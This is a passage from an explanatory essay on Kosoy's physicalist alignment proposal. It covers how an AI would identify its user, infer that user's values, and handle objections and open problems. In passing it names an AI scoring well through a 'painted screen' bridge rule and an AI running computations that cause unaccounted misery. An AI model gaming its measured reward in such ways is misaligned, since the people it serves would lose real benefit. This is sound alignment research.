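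The AI identifies the user by causal closeness. In this framework, one computation affects another if its result determines whether the other runs or what input it receives. Kosoy imagines an AI that starts up in a room with its user. The user can read everything the AI puts on a terminal, and the AI watches the user through a camera. This creates a short causal loop between them. Early in its history, the AI has no such loop with any other agent. The designers would have to make sure that nothing else in the room forms one with the AI. Kosoy compares failing to do this to *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's machine.

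The AI pursues the values the user had before the AI influenced them, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind. It still has access to the user's whole policy, because an agent here is a program, which specifies a response to every input. This should help to distinguish the plant reward from the soil reward, which fitted Alice's daily watering equally well. If Alice saw that the soil was flooded, she would wait if she wanted a living plant, but would have no reason to wait if she wanted soil that isn't dry.

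The procedure also takes a new approach to relating the user's interface to the AI's. The AI is supposed to find the user's boundary, inputs and outputs in its own model of the universe, so no designer supplies a translation. Kosoy doesn't know where that boundary would lie for real people, and suspects that part of their inner mental life would count as input and output.

The third step has a gap. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions must be essentially equivalent if the same ideal policy is optimal for both. A later note in the agenda says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. The inference would probably be exact only for a perfectly rational user, whom no AI could improve on. For anyone else, errors in the inferred utility might cancel the benefit of better optimization. Kosoy's preferred remedy is an AI that runs computations faster than the user,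 or runs some that the user can't.

The simple version also averages over hypotheses in a way that may treat some possible users badly. A refinement would also infer each possible user's beliefs, then choose a policy by Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing gains relative to a fallback. The fallback would be the simple version's policy.

### Is Alice a physicalist?

To infer Alice's utility, the AI needs a model of the kind of agent she is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves three options open.

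If people are physicalists, Alice's values already concern computations, and the AI can adopt them directly. Under the original theory, she would then have to accept the monotonicity principle on reflection. The repair removes that requirement, but it doesn't show that her values concern computations.

Alternatively, Alice could be a Cartesian agent while the AI is a physicalist. The AI would then have to physicalize her loss with recipes like those above. Under the original theory, it would ignore any computations she wants to prevent, though Kosoy thinks this may not matter much because the AI would have no strong incentive to run them. The repaired theory allows the AI to take them into account, but the designer must then decide how to evaluate a world with two Alices, one happy and one miserable, because Alice's Cartesian loss doesn't determine this. Using the better-off copy's loss satisfied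 the monotonicity requirement. Without that requirement, the designer could just as well use the worse-off copy's loss or an average.

The last option, which Kosoy calls a transcartesian AI, privileges the user's position instead of the AI's own. Every hypothesis includes a map from physical states to Alice's history of actions and observations, and the loss can be any function of that history. The question of monotonicity never arises. But the map is a bridge rule, and the AI is again scoring the user's own history, with the painted screen as an obvious way to score well. Kosoy notes that hidden rewards could be added. The bridge rule could also lead the AI to believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy doesn't count this as misalignment, because a Cartesian Alice would find the same hypothesis convincing.

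If Alice and the AI are both physicalists, the argument that they will agree rests on Kosoy's conjecture that physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions. Suppose that simulators want to deceive the AI about its surroundings. The AI observes Alice closely, so they have to simulate her as well, and a physicalist Alice would count that simulation as part of her own life. She and the AI should therefore take the possibility about equally seriously. But a crude imitation of Alice might fool the AI even if she would not recognize it as herself. Kosoy replies that an imitation good enough to fool the AI might not be so crude, and that the agent detector could accept rough copies if necessary.

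### Doubts about the programme

Nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent learns to act well in reasonable time. Even for infra-Bayesian agents in general, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the provable guarantees "pretty weak", but says the theory may bring us closer to better ones. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (first author Appel) has since extended one of the most general theories of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents, with slightly looser bounds than the original. It covers reinforcement learning and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Nobody has yet extended these results to agents that care about which computations run.

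Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for that case. A physicalist agent can't in general learn which theory of physics is true, because some experiments do irreversible damage. But it could learn mathematical facts by running programs on a simulator before it acts. The definition ignores any loss that these test runs cause, on the grounds that we should judge an agent by its decisions and not its thoughts. This exemption is awkward when the user's values concern computations, because the AI could run M to learn its output, and the misery that Alice wants to prevent would not count as loss.

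The amount of computation required is also unknown. With only ten programs that each output 0 or 1, there are 1,024 computational universes, and the number of pairs (y, α) has more than 300 digits, so no practical agent could list them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replies that a specification is not an algorithm. For some simple classes of environment, efficient learners come close to the ideal without considering every hypothesis. Kosoy hopes for something similar here, but nobody has worked out the details.

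Other critics object to the claim that all value lies in computations. If the claim is true, the timing of events does not matter in itself. A computer could run each day of Alice's life a thousand years after the last, and could even run some days out of order if it could work out her memories in advance. Many people would deny that this is as good as an ordinary life, and a powerful AI would impose the assumption on them too. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* treats this kind of dependence on philosophical premises as a reason not to build an all-powerful AI that maximizes a utility function at all. Kosoy answers that the proposals are directions for research, and that nobody should build such an AI until people are far more confident in the premises.

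A more practical doubt is that the first AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous may be collections of rough heuristics, as people are, and theorems about ideal agents may not help much in understanding them. Kosoy replies that an AI lacking some fundamental aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and that an AI with that aspect is probably misaligned if no one understands why it has it. This argument supports studying agency in general more than it supports physicalism. In comments on the agenda, one reader rates such theory below plans to automate alignment research, while another argues that automated researchers will need well-defined problems and that Kosoy's are good candidates.

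Few people have worked on those problems so far. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy, describes the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a team of two, Kosoy and Appel. The team had spent about $400,000 over the previous year and wanted to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing. CORAL's main topics are how learners can exploit the way complex regularities are built from simpler ones, how agents can reason about their own computations, and how several learning agents interact. The request lists superimitation as one candidate for an alignment protocol, but physicalism is not among the main topics. In January 2026, Kosoy invited applications from researchers who wanted mentoring.
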